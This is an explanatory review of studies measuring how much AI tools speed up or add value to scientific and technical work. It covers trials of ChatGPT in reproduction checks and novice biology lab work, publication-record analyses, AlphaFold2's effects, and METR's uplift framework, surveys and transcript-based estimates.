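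There was more room for AI to help or harm when teams looked for errors, and teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it (p = 0.006). The teams with AI were no more likely to report false errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people without AI may have tried harder, while the others left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. Participants were not paid for doing well, and all became co-authors regardless of the result, so effort may have varied. The result resembles BCG's clothing case, in which consultants who used GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more often.

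In focus groups held the following spring, participants from the AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their recorded times did not differ significantly from those of the teams without AI. The trial was too small to exclude a modest speedup, though METR's developers also reported a speedup that did not appear in their measured times.

The AI-led teams' 37% success rate included human help, since several researchers spent hours passing files and error messages to a chatbot. A tool that usually fails could still be useful for this job, because it is easy to check whether its numbers match the paper's. A journal could try the tool on every paper and send people only the ones on which it fails.

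The tools have also changed a great deal since 2024. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) makes the claim in its title about newer systems. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomized study of what an agent adds to a person's work. Five people, all co-authors with experience in this kind of checking, reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with and without OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4. The study is therefore a useful test of a 2026 agent used by skilled people, but a poor guide to how much the average scientist gains.

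### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work poses a difficulty that checking code doesn't, because a person can follow written advice correctly in every detail she notices and still contaminate her cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. In one group, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which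 group had produced them.

The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

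Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost identical. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the main result provides little information about whether the models helped.

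Participants with language models did better on partial results, getting further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to estimate the effect on a typical task. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. A novice with a 20% chance of completing a task without AI would have a 28% chance with it at the central estimate, and between 15% and 52% across the interval.

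The participants' chat logs help explain why the gain was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't.

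Unlike METR's developers, the AI users became less convinced over time that AI was helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

This trial tested novices, so it provides no direct evidence about working biologists. Hong and colleagues expect experts to benefit more, because they can recognize a wrong sequence and know what to ask next. But experts already know how to grow cells, the task where the novices gained most, and METR's first trial found that people who know their work well may have little to gain. Both arguments are plausible, and this trial can't settle which matters more.

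### More manuscripts from people who write with AI

Publication records cover working scientists in their ordinary jobs. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

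Nobody recorded which authors used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the abstracts. They compared how often each word appeared in abstracts written before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. A new abstract scored higher the more its word use resembled the rewrites. The researchers counted an author as an adopter from the first time they posted a paper that scored above a threshold. They compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among similar authors who showed no sign of AI use.

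After adopting AI tools, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than expected from the comparison group. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly saves people the effort of writing in a second language.

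The study can't rule out that scientists adopt AI when they are about to publish more anyway. Its method can flag an author as an adopter only when they post a paper, so it tends to date adoption to productive periods. A scientist who posts six papers a year also has six times as many chances to be flagged as one who posts a single paper, even if both use a chatbot in the same way.

Other errors push the estimate down. The comparison group probably includes some AI users, because heavily edited AI text can look like text written without AI. The method also can't identify which co-author used the tool. Kusumegi and colleagues found a positive association across many versions of the analysis, but say they have not identified a causal effect. The differences by likely native language make it plausible that at least part of the effect is real.

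More manuscripts need not mean more good research. Among papers without signs of AI, those written in more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers with signs of AI, those written in more complex language were less likely to do so. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Editors could once treat careful, sophisticated prose as weak evidence of careful research, but chatbots can now produce such prose even when the research is poor.

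### Three times as many papers, on narrower topics

The largest publication study finds a much bigger difference between scientists who use AI and those who don't. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since accepted by *Nature*) analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

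Most of the papers this study counts as AI papers used older machine-learning methods, such as networks that classify images, as part of the research itself. The researchers trained a language model to recognize AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and it agreed well with human experts. It can't detect unmentioned use of ChatGPT to write code or a draft, which is the kind of use Kusumegi and colleagues tried to find.

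The threefold gap in output is much weaker evidence that AI raises output than the change in output after adoption, because the gap mostly reflects differences between people. Prolific scientists would be more likely to count as AI users even if AI did not raise their output. The study identified 0.75% of the papers as AI papers. If every paper had that chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of having written at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 30 papers would have about a 20% chance.

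Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This comparison removes some of this bias, but it doesn't account for differences that arise later, such as a large grant that pays for more staff and more computing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully identify what causes the association.

The researchers measured the range of topics with a model that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew samples of AI papers and other papers and measured how widely each sample spread. AI papers covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same popular problem. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

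The paper describes this as a contraction of science's focus, but the 4.6% compares AI papers with other papers. AI research could be narrower than other research while science as a whole covers as much ground as before, particularly when AI papers are so few. The risk to science is that AI draws people away from questions with little data, and the comparison alone doesn't show how many have moved.

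Other studies of publication records find different effects because they measure different things. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited slightly newer and less famous papers, and more books. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI use was associated with more novel and more highly cited papers, depending on how researchers used it, though it describes its measures as indirect. A scientist can read more widely and combine ideas in new ways while still working on the same popular problem as many others. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining the language, structure and range of topics of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025.

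### What changed after AlphaFold

AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, offers a cleaner test. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, which affect what the proteins do and which drugs can attach to them. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain, often almost as accurately as an experiment.

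Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, explain why AlphaFold is easier to study than a chatbot. It does one well-defined job, and it surprised the field, so scientists had little chance to change their plans in advance. Google DeepMind also released the first 365,000 predictions on a known date, in July 2021, and had expanded them to cover more than 200 million proteins a year later.

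Scientists kept depositing experimental structures in the main public database at about the same rate as before the release. By early 2024, more than 60% of new deposits relied on data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures as often as before.

The predictions changed how scientists did the experiments. In the most common method, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the resulting pattern, which is much easier if they start from a similar known shape. Before 2021, that shape had to come from an earlier experiment. Scientists can now start from a prediction, and their use of this shortcut rose sharply for proteins with no similar solved structure.

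Scientists still have reasons to do experiments. According to research that Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the positions that AlphaFold2 predicts with very high confidence are meaningfully wrong. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug developer may need to know its shape when a drug is attached. Scientists may also keep doing experiments because they have spent their careers learning how.

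Hill and Stein looked for effects outside structural biology by comparing proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with those that did. The release gave scientists a lot of new information about the first group and very little about the second. Mohnen and Gans (2026) instead compared proteins whose structures were predicted well with those predicted poorly. Yu, in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists, and Innovation Growth Lab (2025) compared work that built on AlphaFold2 with other research.

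| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers about previously unsolved proteins, excluding structure papers | 15% to 40% more, relative to solved proteins |
| Hill and Stein | Early laboratory tests of possible drugs on those proteins | No detectable change by 2024 |
| Mohnen and Gans | Experimental structures for proteins with good predictions | 41% more |
| Mohnen and Gans | First experimental structures for unsolved proteins | No increase |
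| Yu | Papers by structural biologists | No change |
| Yu | Citations to their new projects | 10% more |
| Innovation Growth Lab | Chance that a patent cites the work | 23% to 34% higher |

The 41% increase and the steady total that Hill and Stein found can both be right. If scientists published 100 structures a year for well-predicted proteins and 100 for the others, then shifted ten from the second group to the first, the first group would have 110 and the second 90. That is a relative gain of 22% with no additional structures. Similarly, the 15% to 40% increase in papers about unsolved proteins shows that scientists turned toward those proteins, but some of the papers may have replaced work on other proteins.

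The two studies also seem to disagree about the direction of research. Hill and Stein found that it moved toward less-studied proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found that it moved toward existing knowledge. But the studies examined different activities. Biologists who study what proteins do can use a prediction right away, which lets them study proteins they had ignored. Biologists who determine structures by experiment did more follow-up work on proteins whose structures were already solved. Another study, cited by Hill and Stein, found that structural biologists avoided the best-predicted proteins, which is harder to reconcile with the 41% increase.

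AlphaFold2 helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs, already known to be essential for fertilization, recognizes sperm. With almost no effort, the team obtained a predicted structure for a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led them to suspect that this protein joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that attaches to the egg. They still had to test the idea in the laboratory, where experiments confirmed it.

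### Why papers and citations are poor measures of discovery

The inventors of AlphaFold2 shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but the structural biologists in Yu's study did not publish more papers after its release. Their citations rose 10%. Neither measure shows how much AlphaFold2 improved understanding of proteins.

Paper counts have the same weakness as counts of pull requests. Papers vary widely in importance, and scientists can split one project into several papers. AI makes the problem worse because it speeds up writing. If a biologist spends two years on experiments and two months writing, a tool that halves the writing time saves her one month in 26. If she has a pile of unpublished results, the same tool could let her post several extra papers in a year without new experiments, and a study that counts preprints would record this as a large productivity gain.

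Papers that use AI receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, according to Hao and colleagues. Citations mostly measure attention, though they are meant to measure importance, so some of this gap may reflect enthusiasm for AI. Scientists may cite AlphaFold-based work because it is useful, or because many more people are suddenly working on the same thing. AI can also change citation counts by affecting which papers people find.

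In a commissioned analysis of about 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, Innovation Growth Lab found that AlphaFold-based work had an advantage in patent citations similar to that of other frontier developments. A study that compared it only with average research could have credited AI with an advantage that exciting new methods usually have.

The benefits that matter most to the public also take too long to appear. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so Hill and Stein looked at the earliest sign of one, laboratory tests of whether molecules attach to a protein. Drug companies don't publish much of their testing, so even this measure is incomplete. The lack of an increase in these tests by 2024 is therefore weak evidence about AlphaFold2's eventual effect on medicine.

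### A general chatbot and a specialist predictor

AlphaFold2 also shows why a single uplift number can be misleading for science. Its 200 million predicted protein structures are worth far less than the $20 trillion it would cost to determine them by experiment at $100,000 each, because nobody would have paid that much. No structural biologist became millions of times more productive, either. This is large-scale task substitution. Scientists now have structures for proteins they would never have studied by experiment, and most of those structures will probably never matter.

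ChatGPT can help with many parts of a scientist's job, including writing, coding, reading and planning, but mostly by doing things she could do herself. Measuring time saved therefore makes more sense for chatbots, though each saving is small and hard to separate from the rest of her work. Chatbot use is also hard to trace, because a chemist who asks a chatbot to fix her code probably won't mention it, whereas a structural biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 will usually cite it.

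The tools also differ in how easily a user can spot their errors. AlphaFold2 gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, which tracks accuracy well, though imperfectly. A chatbot may give a wrong DNA sequence in the same assured tone as a correct one. The novices in the biology trial couldn't tell the difference, and neither could some of the social scientists who missed major errors while using ChatGPT.

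In both cases, the work that remains limits the gain. With AlphaFold2, scientists still have to do experiments to learn what a protein does before they can use it to design a drug. With chatbots, the limit may be how fast scientists can judge what the tools produce. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to write an empirical paper with access to Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and teammates lost track of each other's work because each person worked in private sessions.

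The pilot can't show how large that burden is, because it was designed to explore how teams work, not to compare them with teams without AI. But it suggests that a trial of individuals could overestimate the gain for a research group. A scientist may produce an analysis in an hour with an agent, but her colleagues still need to understand it before they put their names on the paper.

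## Self-reports, agent transcripts and the gap between speed and value, 2026

Many of the dashboards and small tools that people now build with coding agents would never have existed without AI, like most of the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. Valuing this work at what it would have cost by hand overstates what AI has added. METR spent part of 2026 working out how large the overstatement can be. It also turned to surveys and records of people's work with agents, because trials had become so hard to run. What a survey measures depends on which tasks people have in mind when they answer.

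### Old tasks and new tasks

Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on ten core tasks that take four hours each. AI cuts each core task to 3.2 hours and the time to build a dashboard from 20 hours to one. She never built dashboards before, but now she finishes her core tasks in 32 hours and builds eight dashboards in the remaining eight hours.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a short technical note for METR, define two kinds of uplift that apply to her. Write $x_j^0$ for how many times she does task $j$ in a week before AI and $x_j^1$ for how many times she does it afterwards. The task takes her $t_j^0$ hours without AI and $t_j^1$ hours with it. Then

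$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}, \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

The first measures how many times faster she could do her old week's work with AI, and the second how many times longer her current week's work would take without it. "New tasks" here means everything she does now, including the core tasks.

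| | Core tasks | Dashboards | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old week | 10 | 0 | 40 | 32 | 1.25 |
| New week | 10 | 8 | 200 | 40 | 5 |

So she could truthfully say either that AI makes her 25% faster or that it makes her five times as fast. Her employer would rather know her value uplift, which is how much more her week is worth. When value has natural units, such as revenue, the uplift is the new value divided by the old. Otherwise Cunningham and Whitfill measure it in time, as the hours she would need without AI to achieve something equally good, divided by the hours she works with it.

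### Why value lies in between

Under some assumptions, value uplift can't be lower than uplift on old tasks or higher than uplift on new tasks:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

The main assumption is that value is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that if she did twice as much of everything, it would be worth exactly twice as much. She must also choose her tasks to get the most value from her time, and know how much AI helps with each.

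The proof uses only what she chose and what she could have chosen instead, an approach economists call revealed preference. With AI, her old week's work takes 32 hours, so in 40 hours she could do 12.5 core tasks, worth 1.25 times her old week. She chose ten core tasks and eight dashboards instead, so her new week is worth at least 1.25 times the old one.

The upper limit comes from the choice she made before AI. The work in her new week would have taken 200 hours then, so in 40 hours she could have done a fifth of it, which is two core tasks and 1.6 dashboards. By assumption, that is worth a fifth as much as the new week. She chose to do ten core tasks instead, so her old week was worth at least a fifth as much as the new one, and the new week is worth at most five times the old one.

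The argument works for any number of tasks. If $U_{\text{old}}$ and $U_{\text{new}}$ are the two uplifts and $u$ is the value of a week's work, then

$$u(x^1) \ge u(U_{\text{old}}\,x^0) = U_{\text{old}}\,u(x^0), \qquad u(x^0) \ge u(x^1 / U_{\text{new}}) = u(x^1)/U_{\text{new}}$$

Each inequality holds because she could have chosen the other option, and each equality relies on the assumption about scale. METR (2026) traces the result to Konüs, who proved it in 1924 for the cost of living. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so the measured fall in the cost of living depends on whether a statistician prices last year's shopping or this year's.

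The two limits are close together when AI changes the relative time that tasks take only a little. METR gives the example of an engineer who divides her day equally between documents and pull requests, and who values a day at the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. If AI doubles her speed on pull requests, the uplift is 33% on old tasks, 41% in value and 50% on new tasks. If it makes her five times as fast on pull requests, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. As agents improve, time measurements therefore leave more room for disagreement about value.

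None of the assumptions is quite true of real people. Twice as many experiments may produce less than twice as much knowledge. People also choose tasks because they are fun or good practice, and they may misjudge how much AI helps, as developers in METR's 2025 study did. Someone who misjudges this could shift her effort to tasks where AI slows her down and produce less than before. METR acknowledges that problems like these could reverse the inequalities.

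The distinction also makes it harder to draw conclusions about value from METR's two trials. In both, developers already had access to AI when they listed their tasks, so METR thinks the lists probably fall somewhere between old tasks and new ones.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap between speed and value is widest for tasks that people would never have done by hand but do a lot of once AI makes them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks" when they are worth much less than the time they would have taken by hand.

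*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes. But earlier tools had already made such apps much quicker to build, and he still hadn't thought them worth building, so he concluded that the gain in value was modest. Kwa (2026), also of METR, lists examples from colleagues, including diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check.

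Such work can be valued by the most time someone would spend on it. Suppose the researcher would spend up to six hours on the most useful dashboard, four on the next, three on the third, two each on the fourth and fifth, and one each on the last three. The eight together are then worth 20 hours to her. She builds them in eight hours, so she gains 12. The uplift on new tasks includes 152 hours saved on the dashboards, and the uplift on old tasks includes none. She also saves eight hours on core tasks, so her total gain is 20 hours. If her old week was worth the 40 hours she put into it, her value uplift is 1.5.

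In economists' terms, the list of hours she would spend on each dashboard is her demand curve, and her gain is the area under it between the old time per dashboard and the new. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that for Cadillac tasks, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor. If a dashboard had taken 2,000 hours by hand instead of 20, her uplift on new tasks would be about 400, but the dashboards would be no more useful.

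The same reasoning gives a minimum value for barely useful code. Kwa notes that most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on it. Since they choose to write it when they could be writing something else, an amount that would take an hour by hand should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of their ordinary handwritten code.

Work can be valuable even if nobody did it before, because the earlier neglect shows only that it was worth less than the time it would have taken. In April 2026, an engineer at Anthropic directed Claude to make more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably the fixes weren't worth four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have started on them, but they could easily have been worth several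 months.

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while growth in the wider economy remains modest. These tasks also create a problem for economy-wide estimates of AI's effect. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude could raise productivity by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly use it for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks about five times as fast. They then used Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation that multiplies a task's share of costs before the speedup by the logarithm of the speedup.

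METR thinks the result is probably too high. The 11% refers to broad kinds of work, such as preparing memos, while the fivefold speedup comes from particular requests that people made to Claude. Someone might draft a memo five times as fast with Claude when the facts are already in a file, but get no help with a memo that depends on what she remembers from a meeting. If people mostly ask for the first kind of memo, and ask more often because it is so quick, a large measured speedup could come with a small gain in value.

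### What 349 technical workers reported

METR tried to measure value directly in a survey from February to April 2026. The 349 people whose answers it kept included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but using coding agents for only seven months.

The survey defined value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and measured it with three questions. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. For speed, they separately estimated how much longer the tasks themselves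 would have taken without AI.

The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR expected speed to exceed value if people were using AI for extra tasks of lower value. It was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because a little time spent on a task that AI makes much faster can greatly raise the overall speed uplift. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her speed uplift for the week is 3.9 times, even if AI doesn't speed up her other 36 hours of work.

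Answers to the value questions were not fully consistent. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that she could have produced half its value in one month, but METR found a noticeable discrepancy between answers to those two questions. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, since people sharing a job lose time coordinating, but found no clear sign of that. The range from 1.4 to 2 therefore partly reflects how people respond to different wordings.

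Respondents also estimated their value uplift for other years.

| Date | Median value uplift |
|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| March 2027, forecast | 2.5 |

METR notes that the 2025 figure of 1.3 fits what the developers in its first trial believed at the time. That makes it a credible record of beliefs, but the agreement is no evidence of a real gain, because the trial measured a slowdown. METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5 for 2027 report it that year.

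#### Who answered

METR found its respondents on GitHub, in academic directories, on X and among its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, but the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to finish a long questionnaire. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average. Payment should have attracted some people with no particular interest in the subject, but it can't correct for who METR reached.

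The researchers removed ten of the 359 responses because they showed repeated signs of carelessness, such as time allocations that added up to far more than a full week or value estimates that contradicted the speed estimate. Only about a third of respondents had no warning signs. Stricter or looser filters hardly changed the medians for value, but they did change the median for speed, which is close to the boundary between two common answers.

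People reported larger gains if they used AI more, had used it for longer, worked at startups, or used Claude Code or Codex. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to correct too far. Their work may also offer fewer opportunities to use AI. METR leans weakly toward the view that its employees were more accurate, which would mean the typical respondent's figure is too high.

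#### Seven people who claimed ten times the value

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had publicly visible work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change in its value. It doubted two others because they described agents doing things that, in METR's experience, agents could not yet do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought speed or quantity described it better than value. It had too little information about the last two.

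METR could not confirm any of the seven claims. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, where errors are most likely, so they are much weaker evidence about someone who answered 2. METR considers the medians plausible but suspects that many people would have given lower numbers if they had thought longer about the questions.

METR also asked respondents how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary, and some answers exceeded 100%. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude had estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce, so someone whose output doubles might still rationally give up very little. In a future survey, METR would like to take away people's AI access for a month with some probability, so that a careless answer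 could have consequences for them.

### Estimating uplift from agent transcripts

Coding agents leave a full record of what a person asked for and what the agent did. Amy Deng of METR estimated uplift from 5,305 such transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. This method did not require anyone to work without AI.

Her method divides an estimate of how long each day's work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it. She measured the time spent by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A window counted once even if the person was directing three agents in it, which avoids the problem that overlapping agents caused for the time records in METR's second trial.

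Language models produced the first number. GPT-4o summarized the agent's actions at each turn but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript, judged which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. Deng told it to count no time for failed or abandoned requests, for fixing silly bugs the agent had introduced, or for setting up the agents.

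The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once she allowed for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person. The last column is calculated from the others and assumes an eight-hour day in which AI sped up only the work with Claude Code.

| Person | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time-savings factor | Factor over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
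| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 (no other hours) |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

By this measure, person A did roughly 130 hours' worth of unaided work on an average day. He wrote detailed plans and testing instructions first, which let some agents run alone for one to three hours, and he often had more than ten sessions open. In the most extreme transcript, he typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools for building knowledge graphs. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, 196 times the roughly four minutes of his own time estimated by the method. It is very unlikely that he would have spent 13 hours on that comparison without the agent.

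Among the seven people, those who ran more agents at once had higher factors. Deng takes this as a sign that METR's trials, in which developers worked on one task at a time, could have understated what agents can do. But people might also use parallel agents to do more low-value work, and seven people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

#### How far to trust the judge

Deng checked the judge against 34 estimates by people. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs and ranked the tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. For one person, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates.

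With an error of that size, the judge can distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10 but not a factor of 2 from a factor of 4. The people who supplied the comparison were also guessing, as the developers in METR's first trial had been. Agreement with them shows that the judge's estimates are similar to an engineer's, which is useful but doesn't test those estimates against actual times.

#### Why the figure is a soft upper bound

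The judge's time estimates were longer than people's in most of the 34 cases. Deng suggests several reasons. The judge tends to count a session as successful if the person leaves without complaining. Because it processes one transcript at a time, it can count the same work twice when someone gives up and restarts in a new session. Its estimates are also based on a general engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in. When several staff members estimated their own factor for a few days, every answer was below the method's central estimate.

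Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't do without AI, raise the figure further. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours, so treating them as worthless would cut that person's factor roughly in half.

The transcripts don't capture all of a person's work. People open Claude Code when they expect it to help, so the factor leaves out tasks on which it wouldn't have helped. Person G's factor was 2.1, but they used the agent for little more than an hour a day, which comes to only about 1.2 over the whole day. Time spent away from the keyboard is a smaller problem. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without sending a message, the method counts none of that time.

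The measured factors are only a soft upper bound because some errors could make them too low. A single message counts as ten minutes, which overstates the time of anyone who checks on an agent briefly. Someone who also gets a lot of help from a chatbot with writing or planning could have a higher uplift overall than on code, though Deng doubts that this applies to the seven. She concludes that the true gain was positive but probably much lower than the measured factors.

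### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI applied Deng's idea to the pull requests that OpenAI's core Codex contributors merged. It asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the hours of work behind each pull request from its description and a sample of the changes, and it used the middle estimate. The models ranked the pull requests by size in almost the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

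| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with 12 or more hours of estimated work | Days with 24 or more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete. The 2% for spring 2025 covers only two days of work, so the rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% in spring 2026 is better evidence. That six-month change within one group of engineers is much too large to be chance if the estimates are even roughly consistent over time.

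A day credited with more than 24 hours of work isn't quite proof of uplift, because Epoch spreads each pull request's hours over the days on which the contributor committed changes to it. An engineer who worked on something for a week and committed it all on Friday would appear to have done the whole week's work in a day. Epoch has no record of true working hours to check this against. The judges also saw less than Deng's judge did, so her comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to them.

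Three quarters of the days in the last period contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. Each could be a normal day's work without AI or a short day with it, so the data are more informative about the growing number of exceptional days than about the typical day.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's repeated surveys of its own employees have had more attention than most because these employees use AI to build AI. In an August 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers said that they used Claude in 59% of their work on average and that it raised their productivity by 50% (Anthropic, 2025). They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. The company also reported that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code.

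The question's wording limits what we can conclude from the 50% figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered bands, such as getting 40% to 60% more done in the same time, with a final band for anything over 100%. The 14% of respondents in that final band gave the same answer whether their output had slightly more than doubled or grown tenfold. The question also left unclear whether "more done" meant more tasks or more valuable ones.

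Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done, including interactive dashboards, tests and documentation. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, this comes to about 16% of everything they did. For someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150, that would be about 24 units, or nearly half of the gain. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different people, but it suggests that even in 2025 a good part of the reported gain was in new kinds of work whose value is hard to know.

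Answers about time spent on particular kinds of task clustered at both extremes, and some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. They mentioned having to clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. Respondents weren't anonymous and all worked for the company that sells Claude, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

#### The fourfold figure

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with it as without any AI. METR's respondents reported smaller gains of 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value.

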